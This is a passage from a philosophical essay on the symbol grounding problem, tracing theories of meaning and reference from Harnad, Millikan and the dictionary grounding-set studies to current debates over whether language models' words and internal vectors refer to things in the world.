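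Searle's story is meant to cover any program, so it doesn't specify whether the rulebook is of this kind. A stored list of conversations wouldn't contain a second model. Schank's restaurant script is in between, since it contains a general outline of a restaurant visit but no recordings of any actual restaurant.

It is harder to say whose interpretation this would be. The connection between 左灯 and the cards belongs to the system, because the rules use it to produce answers and would do so even if no Chinese speaker ever read the answers. But it only connects marks with other marks, and in a sealed room nothing connects the cards with one lamp rather than the other. If programmers wrote the cards after watching the lamps, the cards are about those lamps because of what the programmers saw and how they use Chinese. Searle is right at least that the second model's connection to the lamps comes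 from its programmers.

In Xing's example, Tom could learn about the falling star from Mary because he could already interpret her words. The sealed room can connect its words with things outside only through the people who wrote its records. Xing's requirement that people use a mark to refer to something doesn't help either, because the Chinese speakers outside meet it on their own.

Now suppose a camera prints the cards, stamping 红 when red light reaches a pixel and 绿 when green light does. If the left lamp changes color, the next card will be different, and so will the room's answers. The links from 左灯 to the cards and from the cards to the lamp would work without a reader. It would be reasonable to say that the system has an interpretation of a few Chinese words, which outsiders could discover or get wrong.

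Searle would object that the man still doesn't know that 左灯 has anything to do with a lamp. That is true, but the camera and the rulebook connect 左灯 to the lamp, so we shouldn't expect to find that connection in the man's own model. If Searle instead insists that *somebody* must be aware of what the cards are about, he is asking for conscious understanding, and the camera won't satisfy him. But the man's ignorance isn't evidence about whether the rest of the system has that understanding.

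## Grounding symbols in something other than symbols

A camera can stamp 红 when it detects red light without anyone reading the output, but someone who knew Chinese had to choose that character and wire the camera to produce it. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks how a system could have an interpretation that is "intrinsic to the system" instead of "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Solving this *symbol grounding problem* requires explaining what, other than more symbols, connects a system's symbols to what they are about.

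### The Chinese/Chinese dictionary

Suppose a woman tries to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition she looks up is made of characters she can't read, and looking those up only leads to more. Harnad thinks the task is difficult but perhaps possible if she already speaks English. People have deciphered ancient scripts with little more to go on, but they already knew a language and could guess what the texts were likely to be about. Haugeland's machine without a manual is similar, because only someone who knew arithmetic could work out that its tokens were about numbers.

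Harnad thinks someone who knew no language at all could never learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. She would go from one meaningless string to another, and a library of everything ever written in Chinese would help no more than the dictionary. He thinks a mind that consisted only of symbol manipulation would be in the same position.

Defenders of such models usually replied that the symbols get their meaning when somebody connects the system to the world "in the right way", for example by attaching a camera. Harnad doesn't deny this, but he thinks it leaves nearly all of the problem unsolved, because a camera delivers patterns of light and the system still has to pick out the horses in them.

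### Horses, stripes and zebras

Harnad begins his own proposal with people's ability to *discriminate* and *identify* what they see, such as horses. To discriminate is to judge whether two views are the same and how much they differ. To identify is to give the same name to every horse and to nothing else. He thinks these abilities need different internal representations.

- An *iconic representation* is an internal copy of the pattern that a thing casts on the senses, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. Comparing two of these copies is enough for discrimination. It isn't enough for identification, because there are endlessly many horse shapes and they shade into mule shapes.
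- A *categorical representation* is what remains of an icon after a filter has kept only the features that reliably distinguish horses from the things one might confuse with them. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn the filter by guessing names and receiving feedback. The name "horse" then becomes attached to the filter's output.

He doesn't think that either of these means anything yet. An icon of a horse is no more about a horse than a photo is, and a system that only produces the right name in front of the right animal has what he calls an "inert taxonomy". Meaning requires that the system also combine its names into descriptions. If "horse" and "stripes" both have detectors behind them, the system can store

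"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

and identify a zebra the first time it sees one. "Zebra" gets its grounding from the other two words. (The Chinese dictionary entry for "zebra" also amounts to "striped horse".) The "&" hides a problem that "red lamp" raised earlier, since a horse in a striped blanket is also a horse with stripes. The system needs a convention for combining the two words as well as detectors for them.

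Harnad's system is no longer a formal system in the strict sense. We could exchange `p` and `q` everywhere in the pq-system without affecting how it works, but we can't exchange "horse" and "stripes" in Harnad's system, because they are attached to detectors that respond to different things.

Harnad proposes two tests for whether such a system's interpretation belongs to it. The system has to be a proper symbol system, with rules for combining its symbols, and be able to discriminate, identify and describe everything those symbols refer to. He admits that passing both tests wouldn't guarantee it had captured "subjective meaning".

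### How many words need grounding?

If "zebra" can inherit its grounding, so can many other words. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014), which Harnad co-wrote, works out how few words would have to get their meaning from outside the dictionary. The six-word dictionary below illustrates the method.

| Word | Definition | Content words in the definition |
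|---|---|---|
| big | not small | small |
| small | not big | big |
| animal | a creature | creature |
| creature | an animal, big or small | animal, big, small |
| horse | a big animal | big, animal |
| pony | a small horse | small, horse |

We can turn this dictionary into a graph by drawing an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. A *grounding set* is a set of words from which someone could learn all the others by looking up definitions in the right order. For example, {big, animal} is a grounding set because a person who knows those two words can learn "small", then "creature" and "horse", and finally "pony".

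"Big" and "small" define each other, so nobody who knows neither word can learn either from this dictionary. "Animal" and "creature" form another loop. Every grounding set must therefore contain at least one word from each loop. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) proves that this is also sufficient. If the learner knows a word from every loop, the unknown words form no loops among themselves. Tracing back from any unknown word to an unknown word in its definition, and so on, must then end at a word whose definition contains only known words. The learner can learn that word and repeat the process.

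The smallest grounding sets, which the researchers call *MinSets*, each have two words here. The four MinSets pair either "big" or "small" with either "animal" or "creature". Removing the words that define nothing (first "pony", then "horse") leaves a larger set, the *Kernel*. Within the Kernel, "big" and "small" form the *Core*, because their definitions don't depend on any other words. "Animal" and "creature" are *Satellites*.

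Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues applied this to four real dictionaries. Dictionaries don't indicate which meaning of a word a definition uses, so the researchers kept only the first meaning of each word. They also ignored word order and function words such as "not" and "of". No known algorithm finds MinSets quickly in every graph, so they found exact answers only for the two smaller dictionaries. For the larger ones, they accepted nearly minimal sets after several days of computation.

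| | Cambridge | Longman | Merriam-Webster | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words (first meanings only) | 25,132 | 31,026 | 91,388 | 85,195 |
| Kernel | 2,241 | 2,326 | 10,955 | 9,802 |
| Core | 2,009 | 1,786 | 7,977 | 6,392 |
| Smallest grounding set found | 373 | 452 | 1,396 | 1,094 |

These sets make up 1.3 to 1.5 percent of the words. The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries are for learners, and their editors tried to define everything with 2,000 common words. They didn't quite succeed, but the analysis suggests that fewer than 500 words could have been enough. Each dictionary has a vast number of MinSets, so no particular list of words is indispensable. On average, people learn Core words earlier and use them more often than Satellite words, and Satellite words earlier and more often than the rest of the dictionary, but the differences aren't large.

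So a system wouldn't need 25,000 separate detectors to have 25,000 grounded words. A few hundred might do if the definitions are good enough. That condition is hard to meet, because a the definition has to be more specific than "a big animal" for "horse", and even professional definitions often rely on what the reader already knows. The count also leaves out function words such as "not". A learner would need to know what "not" means to learn "small" as "not big", and nobody can point at an example of "not".

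It may not be easy to point at what the words in a MinSet refer to, either. In all four dictionaries, more than half of a MinSet's words come from the Core, whose words are less concrete on average than the Satellites. Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025) report a similar tendency in *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions of Abstract Meaning*. They used software to translate the definitions in eight dictionaries into graphs of concepts, partly to distinguish different meanings of a word. As they reduced these graphs, the remaining concepts tended to be more abstract, although they also tended to be ones that people learn younger. The software failed on many definitions, and when several meanings ended up with one label, they still had to keep only the first.

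Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues expect people to mix experience with definitions throughout their lives, and insist only that the process has to start with some words learned directly. They consider it almost certainly false that children first learn a MinSet by looking and touching and then read the dictionary. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad calls the two ways of learning "direct sensorimotor grounding" and "indirect verbal grounding". The dictionary studies concern only the verbal kind. They don't explain how a detector connects a word to one thing and not another, and a mistake in that connection would spread to every word that depends on it.

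### What is the frog's signal about?

Suppose a system's "horse" detector responds to a mule one foggy evening. The response is a mistake only if the detector is about horses. If it is about horses and mules-in-fog, the response is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes content as normative, because people evaluate beliefs as true or false. A theory of what makes a state about one thing and not another must therefore allow for error.

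Philosophers often use frogs as a test case for such theories. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described nerve fibers from a frog's eye that fire when a small dark object moves across the frog's field of view. The frog then snaps with its tongue and usually catches a fly. But it will also snap at a small dark pellet flicked past it.

The simplest theory is that a signal is about whatever causes it. Fred Dretske gave a precise version of this idea in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). A signal r carries the information that s is F, for someone with background knowledge k, exactly when

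P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1.

In other words, the signal has to make it certain that s is F, and the background knowledge alone must not. In a pond where only flies set off the frog's signal, the signal carries the information that a fly is there. But if pellets sometimes set it off too, the probability of a fly drops below 1, and the signal no longer carries that information even when there is a fly. It still carries the information that something small and dark is moving, which is also true of pellets. So by this definition no signal carries false information, and the frog never makes a mistake. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because each apparent error adds another alternative to what the signal is about, as in "fly or pellet."

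Dretske first suggested that a state gets its content during a learning period, after which errors become possible. Jerry Fodor objected that a pellet would also have set off the signal during the learning period, had one appeared. So even if the learner met only flies, its training didn't make the signal specific to them. Frogs also don't seem to need to learn to detect flies. Dretske later held that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, which allows for error because something can fail to perform its function.

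Ruth Millikan developed a more thoroughly biological theory, based on functions. In this kind of theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a thing's function is usually what natural selection or a similar process selected it for. Millikan distinguishes the *producer* of a signal from its *consumer*, which is whatever responds to it. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies this distinction to a monkey's alarm call. The monkey that calls is the producer, the monkeys that respond are the consumers, and the call is true when their response would help them survive. If they respond by climbing trees, and this helps when a leopard is nearby, the call means that a leopard is nearby.

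The consumer of the frog's signal is the mechanism inside the frog that snaps and swallows. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive when the dark speck was food. For Millikan, the signal therefore means something like "food there", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. It would be a mistake even if pellets outnumbered flies, because the signal's meaning depends on how the mechanism helped the frog's ancestors, not on what usually causes the signal now.

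Whether we interpret a representation by its producer or its consumer can change whether we count it as correct. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets called magnetosomes, which line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere this leads them downward, away from surface water whose oxygen would poison them. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of lecture notes, contrasts two readings. The magnets represent north if we go by what they indicate, but the direction away from oxygen if we go by what they do for the bacterium. If someone carries the bacterium to the southern hemisphere, the magnets lead it up toward the oxygen, so they are still correct on the first reading but wrong on the second.

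PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content* gives indeterminacy as the main objection to theories like Millikan's. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly everything small, dark and moving was food, so selection for catching flies, catching food or snapping at dark specks would have produced the same frog. Karen Neander argued that the frog's visual signal means "small dark moving thing", since the visual system evolved to respond to such things. On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly, even though it isn't food. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes a similar dispute over whether neurons that dragonflies use in hunting represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot.

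Another worry is that these theories depend entirely on history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of him. The copy would talk as he did, but its parts would have no history of natural selection. On Millikan's account, it would have no beliefs at first. Many people find that hard to accept, though the case may be too far-fetched to be a good test.

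### Conceptual role

Gilbert Harman and Ned Block defended *conceptual role semantics*, the theory that a word or thought gets its meaning from the part it plays in a system's perception, reasoning and decisions. The theory works well for Sherlock Holmes because people draw many inferences about him, even though he can't cause anything and no detector evolved to detect him.

Conceptual role theory explains much less about the frog. Specks cause the signal and the signal causes snapping, but as far as anyone knows, the frog doesn't infer anything else from it, such as that a pellet wasn't food and the next one should be left alone. By contrast, a person who bites into a wax apple can discover her mistake because her concept of an apple is connected with taste, fruit and trees. A supporter of the theory might reasonably conclude that the frog's signal has no content as definite as "fly" or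 "food".

Human error causes a different problem for the theory. A man who thinks that whales are fish draws different inferences from "whale" than a biologist does. If all his inferences contribute to the meaning, he has a true belief about whatever his own word means rather than a false belief about whales. To avoid this, the theory needs a way to distinguish inferences that fix the meaning from those that merely express opinions, and no one has found a generally accepted one.

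Purely internal roles also can't determine reference, as the permutation argument and the backward-wired camera showed. Harman responded by extending roles into the world, so that seeing and handling apples is part of the role of "apple". Block kept roles inside the head and added reference as a separate factor. Either way, some causal or functional account has to explain how the word connects to apples.

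None of these theories fully passes the test. Millikan's explains error best, because it gives the signal a function that it can fail to perform, but that function can be described in more than one way.

### Taddeo and Floridi's demand

An engineer could make a robot's word "horse" refer to horses just by programming in a good horse detector, but then the robot would have borrowed the category from her. Taddeo and Floridi (2005), in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, drew up a condition to rule this out. Their *zero semantical commitment condition*, or Z condition, requires that

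- no meanings are present in the system from the start,
- nobody who already has meanings supplies them from outside, and
- the system uses only resources that aren't themselves meaningful, such as sensors, motors and algorithms.

They then reviewed eight proposed solutions to the grounding problem and concluded that all eight break the condition.

To argue against Harnad, Taddeo and Floridi imagine a robot called PERC that sees through a video camera and is supposed to learn the category "quadruped animal". If its neural network learns from labeled examples, people have to choose the examples and correct its answers. If the network looks for groups in unlabeled data, people still have to bias it toward some kinds of groups and check afterward whether the groups make sense. Taddeo and Floridi conclude that the meaning comes from the people involved.

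This argument is more convincing about labeling than about checking or feedback. An engineer who labels ten thousand photos does pass on her own categories to the network. But checking the network after training doesn't change it, and only tells her whether she got what she wanted. Feedback can also come from something that has no meanings of its own, as when an animal gets sick from a poisonous berry and learns to avoid it.

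Two years later, Taddeo and Floridi proposed a solution of their own. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, describes how it works for a simple wall-following device. The device's internal states correlate directly with its actions, and these states serve as the first meanings of its symbols. Taddeo and Floridi say the device satisfies the Z condition because it has no goals, whether built in or supplied by someone else.

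Müller thinks this leaves them with a dilemma. If the device has no goals, it can't do better or worse, so nothing makes one use of a symbol right and another wrong, and its use of symbols is no more meaningful than a sunflower turning toward the sun. If it does have goals, it violates the Z condition as they have applied it to everyone else. He concludes that nothing could satisfy the condition. Even people probably wouldn't, since they are born with considerable ability to categorize things and learn words from others who already know them. That makes the condition a poor test of whether a machine's symbols are grounded, though the worry behind it is legitimate.

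### Müller's paradox

In his earlier paper on symbol grounding, Müller had asked whether a mind that is nothing but a digital computer could ever acquire meaningful symbols. He argues as follows:

1. Such a mind computes over symbols that either have meaning for it or don't.
2. If they do, it needed meaningful symbols before it could think at all, so its thinking can't be how it got them. At least some of its meanings must be innate.
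3. If they don't, it has no intentional states until grounding has happened. It doesn't want, attend to or take an interest in anything.
4. So it could acquire meanings only by a process that doesn't use any such states.
5. No such process is possible.
6. In both cases, then, a mind that is only a computer must have innate meanings.

Step 5 is the controversial one. Müller supports it with the example of the word "gold". Uses of the word are causally connected to the metal, but also to jewelers' shops and chemistry textbooks. He thinks we have to mention the speaker's desire to refer to the metal in order to single it out from these other causes. Pointing is ambiguous in the same way, since a person who points at a cat is also pointing at an animal and a color.

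One of Harnad's notes unintentionally supports Müller. He considers the possibility that people first applied the word "gold" only to fool's gold, a mineral that looks like gold. He thinks they could later discover their mistake and find real gold, because "gold" would still be the right word for what they "had been trying to pick out all along". If so, the word's meaning was fixed by what people were trying to do, and trying is an intentional state, rather than by the samples or the features people learned from them.

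This shows that people's intentions help determine what their words refer to, but not that every meaningful state needs an earlier intention behind it. If every such state did, the intentions would need earlier intentions too, and nothing could ever have come to mean anything. Making the first meanings innate doesn't avoid this, because innate equipment comes from natural selection, which doesn't want or attend to anything. On a theory like Millikan's, the frog's signals are about food because its ancestors survived more often when the signals and the food went together. The ancestors didn't have to intend this, so the theory describes exactly the kind of process that step 5 excludes.

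Müller suggests that desire is what computers lack, and he could reply that evolution produced desires first and that desires aren't computations. But then he needs a reason to think that no computing system could have desires, and his paradox doesn't provide one. His argument works better against a program that runs in isolation than against a robot whose circuits changed because some of them helped it succeed.

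Luc Steels announced in 2008 that the grounding problem "has been solved". His robots have bodies and sensors, and develop links between objects, concepts and symbols as they communicate with one another. Müller asks who counts their communication as successful, since the programmers defined success. He distinguishes an *easy problem*, how to reproduce what meaning enables people to do, from a *hard problem*, how physical things give rise to meaning at all, which he thinks involves conscious experience. Müller thinks Steels has an answer to the easy problem, and that only this problem is urgent.

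### Auditing a claim of grounding

If nobody agrees on when a symbol is grounded, it may be more useful to measure how well a symbol is grounded for a particular task. *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems* (Quigley and Maynard, December 2025) provides a framework for this. An auditor must first declare the context, the type of meaning (reference to the world, inference or social norms), the disturbances the system should withstand, and the range of situations the results should cover.

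The main example is a robot in a kitchen that hears "Pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl". An auditor then asks questions.

| Requirement | Question about the robot |
|---|---|
| Authenticity | Do the mechanisms that interpret the command run inside the robot (weak form), and did it acquire them through learning or evolution (strong form)? |
| Preservation | Do "red" and "mug" keep their meanings when the robot processes them? |
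| Faithfulness, correlational | Does its interpretation of the whole command match what the speaker meant? |
| Faithfulness, etiological | Does it have the mechanism because the mechanism led to success, and does the mechanism still contribute? |
| Robustness | Do small disturbances, such as a typo or dimmer light, change its interpretation only slightly? |
| Compositionality | If it has learned "left of" and "behind" separately, can it find "the red mug behind the bowl" in a new kitchen? |

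Each answer is a matter of degree. For preservation, let Ψ(σ) be the concept that the robot forms from the word σ, let A be the function that links its concepts to things in the kitchen, and let I(σ) be the intended meaning. The robot passes if

d(A(Ψ(σ)), I(σ)) ≤ ε,

where d is a measure of distance between meanings and ε is the error that the auditor will tolerate. For "mug", d could depend on how far the region of the image that the robot selects overlaps with the actual mug. If the two regions together cover 100 pixels and share 80 of them, the distance is 0.2.

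For etiological faithfulness, the auditor switches a mechanism M off and measures the difference:

average causal effect = E[ P(success | M on) − P(success | M off) ]

If the robot finds the right mug 90 percent of the time with the mechanism and 30 percent without it, the effect is 0.6. The auditor also needs evidence that the robot acquired the mechanism *because* it led to success. This requirement is close to Millikan's notion of function, with training in place of natural selection.

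Quigley and Maynard compare a logician's interpretation of a formal language with ordinary human language. The logician's interpretation scores perfectly on preservation and compositionality, much as the addition reading fits every theorem of the pq-system. But it fails the etiological requirement because somebody stipulated it. They expect human language to do well overall, and they count evolution and development as authentic ways to acquire meanings. That is a much more sensible standard than the Z condition, which rules out innate meanings and meanings learned from teachers.

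The framework is less helpful with the frog. If a frog snaps at 95 flies and five pellets, its error rate is 5 percent when the auditor enters "food" as the intended meaning and zero when she enters "small dark moving thing". The etiological requirement doesn't decide between these meanings, because under either one, a frog without the detector would starve, and natural selection preserved the detector. So an audit can measure how well a state matches a given meaning, but the auditor has to supply that meaning.

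Quigley and Maynard acknowledge that specifying a target doesn't give the agent any meaning. In the kitchen, the target is at least easy to choose, because the person who asked for the mug can say which one she had in mind. The audit then measures how well the robot's interpretation matches hers.

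## Whether the words of language models refer

A kitchen robot can at least point its camera at the mug. A language model trained only on text has never received anything else, which puts it in much the same position as Harnad's learner with the Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Yet if someone asks such a model who Giuseppe Peano was, it will answer that he was an Italian mathematician, and most readers will take this as a true statement about a man who died in 1932. People who argue about whether the model "refers" may be asking any of three questions:

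- Does the word "Peano" in the output refer to Peano?
- Is some state inside the model about Peano?
- Does the model mean anything by the word?

Whether words refer is a separate question from whether their speaker has thoughts about what they refer to. If a woman who knows no Italian reads "Peano era un matematico" aloud from a card, the name refers to Peano, but she has no thoughts about him and doesn't mean anything by it. Conversely, on Millikan's theory, a frog's signal is about food even though frogs have no words.

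### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. This works for small talk, but when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to fight it off with sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. *Agentic Large Language Models* treats the story as an application of Searle's and Harnad's reasoning to language models.

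Bender and Koller define *form* as any observable realization of language, such as marks, pixels, bytes or movements of the mouth. They define *meaning* as a relation between forms and something outside language, in particular *communicative intents*, which are what speakers want to get across. Meaning is then a set of pairs (e, i) of expressions and intents, and understanding e is working out i. The octopus in their thought experiment observes many expressions but no intents. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning, however large it is.

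The story no longer predicts behavior well. A current model can give sensible advice about bears because people have written a lot about them, whereas the octopus had overheard only two islanders chatting. But the argument was also about meaning. Bender and Koller would say that the octopus's replies make sense only because the islander interprets them, and they could say the same about a model's good advice.

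The argument assumes that a learner who receives text receives only form. Because of how it defines meaning, it is mainly about the third question, what the model means. Concluding that the model's *words* don't refer requires the further assumption that a word refers only if whoever produces it grasps its meaning, and the woman with the card is a counterexample to that assumption.

In a 2022 survey, researchers working on language processing were split about evenly on whether a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

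### Do people supply the meaning?

Luciano Floridi, who helped devise the Z condition for grounding, has since defended the skeptical side with a different argument. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) compare two routes by which a person can get from a question to a claim about the world, using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them. In their analysis, the objects are sets and the arrows are relations, which can link one item to several others.

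On the human route, a person in a situation h consults texts and interprets them. On the model route, she types a prompt, the model produces a string, and she interprets the string. Both routes end in a set of propositions, where a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Call the two results P_human(h) and P_AI(h). The model's output is *sound* if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

and otherwise it contains a hallucination. One of their examples is a customer-service chatbot at Klarna, a payments company, that someone asks for help with Python code. The texts behind the chatbot cover only Klarna's services, so correct advice about Python counts as a hallucination. On the other hand, if the texts contain a falsehood and the chatbot repeats it, the output is sound. The definition measures agreement with a human benchmark, as Floridi and colleagues acknowledge, and doesn't bear on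 whether the words refer.

Their case against grounding comes from two other features of the diagram. An arrow for experience runs directly from people to the world, but none runs from the model. The arrow from the model's output to propositions represents something the user does. So people connected "Paris" with Paris, and the model exploits the results. In their terms, it *circumvents* the grounding problem without solving it. When the model outputs "Paris is the capital of France", it makes no claim about the city and only rearranges sentences that people have used to make such claims.

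The mathematics doesn't establish either feature, because Floridi and colleagues built both into the diagram. A user does interpret the output, but a listener also interprets what another person says, and this doesn't show that the speaker's words had no reference before the listener heard them. The missing experience arrow is more important, but people today can refer to Peano without having met him. Floridi and colleagues allow that a person who has never been to Paris can be connected to it through reliable documents, or by belonging to a community that maintains the connection. If documents can do this for a person, we need a reason why they can't do it for a model. Floridi and colleagues answer that a person also has experience of other things and takes responsibility for her claims. This difference is real, but it seems more relevant to what the model means than to what the name refers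 to.

### Inheriting a name

Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that a name gets its reference in a kind of baptism and then passes from speaker to speaker. Later speakers can use it without knowing much about its bearer. Many people have heard only that Peano discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, but Kripke pointed out that Richard Dedekind had discovered them first. If "Peano" referred to whoever fits that description, these people would be talking about Dedekind without realizing it.

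Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) apply this view to machines in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* Ostertag (2025) sets out their argument in order to criticize it in *Language Models and Externalism*. In Mandelkern and Linzen's example, a man called Luke reads an article consisting of the single sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" and repeats it. The sentence is false, since Kurt Gödel proved this, but it is false *about Peano*, so Luke has referred to Peano on the basis of one string of text. Mandelkern and Linzen infer that the strings a model learns from are more than bare form, because their histories of use connect them with their referents, and that this may be enough for the model's words to refer too.

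According to Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Koch (2025) argues that generated text can meet Kripke's conditions for successful reference, at least for proper names and some related terms, because training passes on the reference that the words already had.

This directly challenges the premise of the octopus thought experiment. The word "bear" on the cable has a history that includes bears, so the octopus might refer to bears without any idea what they are like. Baggio and Murphy reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position in *On the referential capacity of language models*. Internalists think meaning depends on what is in a speaker's mind, so they put much less weight on a word's history outside it.

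Ostertag objects that a word's history explains less about its reference than it seems to. Mandelkern and Linzen borrow Putnam's example of Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", yet the word referred to H2O here and to XYZ there. Mandelkern and Linzen say this is because H2O is in the history of our word and XYZ is in the history of theirs. But wherever H2O is in the history of "water", oxygen is too, so the history doesn't explain why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Ostertag considers whether ordinary speakers could defer to chemists, and replies that chemists' own usage varies. A chemist who needs a warm bath for a reaction will accept ordinary water, while one studying the effects of isotopes may want something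 more specific.

This problem is much like the one about the frog, whose signal had both flies and small dark specks in its history. The problem counts against anyone who thinks that history alone fixes reference. But it applies equally to people's words, and people still refer to water. If a model inherits the word from them, it doesn't need to fix the reference again, and a defender of models only has to explain how that inheritance works.

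### Whether inheriting takes an intention

Kripke's own account of inheriting a name's reference is less favorable to models. He thought that someone who picks up a name must "intend when he learns it to use it with the same reference" as the person he got it from. If someone hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark, his use of the name traces back causally to the emperor, but it refers to the aardvark.

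Ostertag therefore thinks that a model's words could in principle refer if models can have intentions of this kind, or if Kripke was wrong to require them, but he doubts that either condition holds. Mandelkern and Linzen think it is an open question whether models have such intentions. Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch reject the requirement because they don't think deferring to other speakers is essential to reference.

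If someone asks a model for a short story about an Italian baker, it may well name him Peano. The name has the same history in the training data whether it appears in that story or in an answer about arithmetic, but the baker isn't the mathematician. So that history can't be all that makes "Peano" refer to the mathematician in the answer but not in the story.

Something in the model or the conversation has to make the difference, and the information the model draws on is a good candidate. When the model writes about arithmetic, it depends on texts about Peano, and a quotation from his biography would be a reason to correct it. What it writes about the baker doesn't depend on those texts and couldn't be corrected from any biography. If a difference of this kind can replace the intention that Kripke requires, models can inherit names. If inheriting a name requires a conscious decision, they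 probably can't, but then it isn't clear that a two-year-old who picks up her brother's name can either.

Cappelen and Josh Dever had already defended an approach along these lines in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). Their main example is SmartCredit, a neural network that helps a bank assess loan applicants. If it outputs "high risk" for a woman called Lucie, the bank acts as though it had received a claim about her, and Cappelen and Dever think it has. They start from theories of reference designed for people and generalize the parts that reflect only how people happen to do things. A baptism, for example, is one way to attach a term to its subject matter, and training on records of which borrowers repaid their loans could be another. For names, they adapt the idea of a mental file, a body of information that is about whoever it came from. SmartCredit's file could then be about Lucie even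 though SmartCredit doesn't intend anything.

Their approach seems right for a system like this, because otherwise Lucie couldn't complain that the output was false. But it is hard to decide which parts of a theory are merely human. Cappelen and Dever treat conscious intentions as a human way of doing something that other systems could do differently, but a skeptic will say that intentions are what make it reference. Mandelkern and Linzen try to avoid this dispute by arguing that the standard theories, without any revision, favor the view that models' words refer.

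### Vector grounding

We can also ask whether states inside a language model refer, not only the words in its output. A language model breaks text into words and parts of words and represents each piece by a *vector*, a long list of numbers. During training it repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct piece more probable. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The vectors are therefore less arbitrary than the `p` and `q` of the pq-system, which we could swap without affecting anything. But similarity between vectors still only relates words to other words.

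In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how a language model's vectors could be about anything outside the model. They distinguish five things people have called grounding.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | The thing itself | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory or motor representations | "Grasp" and the feeling of closing one's hand |
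| Relational | Other linguistic representations | "Paris" and "capital" |
| Communicative | Another speaker's usage | Two people settling which mug they mean by "the red one" |
| Epistemic | A store of knowledge | "Paris" and an encyclopedia entry |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding answers their question. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees, although he thinks the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. In his summary of their reasons, the other four kinds of grounding connect representations only with one another, presuppose the content they are meant to establish, or postpone the question.

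In their view, to have referential grounding, a state must carry information about a thing through causal relations and have a history of selection that gave it the *function* of carrying that information. The second condition comes from theories like Millikan's, with training in place of natural selection.

Suppose a model has an internal state that varies with the latitude of whatever city a text mentions. The model learned this from text, but people wrote the text after traveling, measuring and drawing maps, so the state carries information about where cities are, which meets the first condition. The second condition is harder to meet, because training preserves the state for helping to predict words, which suggests that its function is to track what people *write* about latitude.

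This is why Coelho Mollo and Millière consider *reinforcement learning from human feedback* important. In this later stage of training, people compare a model's answers and an algorithm makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Suppose the question is whether Paris or Rome is farther north. If people prefer "Paris" because Paris is farther north, the training rewards the state for matching the world as well as text. Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow that text prediction alone might be enough in some limited domains.

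The weak point is that people reward what they believe. If most of them share a misconception, training will favor a state that tracks the misconception. The model's state could therefore represent what is true or what convinces the raters, just as the frog's could represent food or small dark moving things. For the latitude of Paris the two hardly ever differ, so someone who accepts a little indeterminacy may not mind. The problem is bigger for claims that the raters can't check.

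Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, doubts that training on human feedback matters. He thinks it controls a model's output without changing its internal representations much, and notes that earlier models had similar semantic abilities without it. He may be right about the representations, but on a historical theory of function, identical states with different histories can have different functions, as with Dennett's vending machine in Panama. So his objection succeeds only if human feedback doesn't help explain why the states persist, for example because training would have left useless states in place too.

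Another reply, from Floridi and colleagues, is that even if a model's internal states track the world, this depends on the grounding people had already given the texts. The dependence is real, but neither of the two conditions rules it out, and most people's beliefs about the latitude of Reykjavik also come entirely from others.

### Profiles of use

Rhee accepts much of this account but thinks it makes reference too simple. We cannot inspect how another person's words "hook onto" objects, as the usual metaphor puts it. We judge that someone is referring to Paris because she can tell it from other places, accept corrections, answer questions and keep talking about the same city. Rhee calls this organized set of abilities a *referential profile*. The word "Paris" belongs to more than one profile because it can also refer to Paris, Texas, and the context determines which profile is relevant.

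On Rhee's view, a model can have only a *derivative* form of reference, which it gets through a long causal chain:

world → human practice → language → training data → parameters → internal states → scores for the next word

Rhee also tries to show where in the mathematics the profiles come from. For each possible next word v, the model computes a score z_v and converts the scores into probabilities p(v). If L is the training loss (a measure of how badly the model predicted the actual next word), then

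∂L/∂z_v = p(v) − 1 for the actual next word, and p(v) for every other word.

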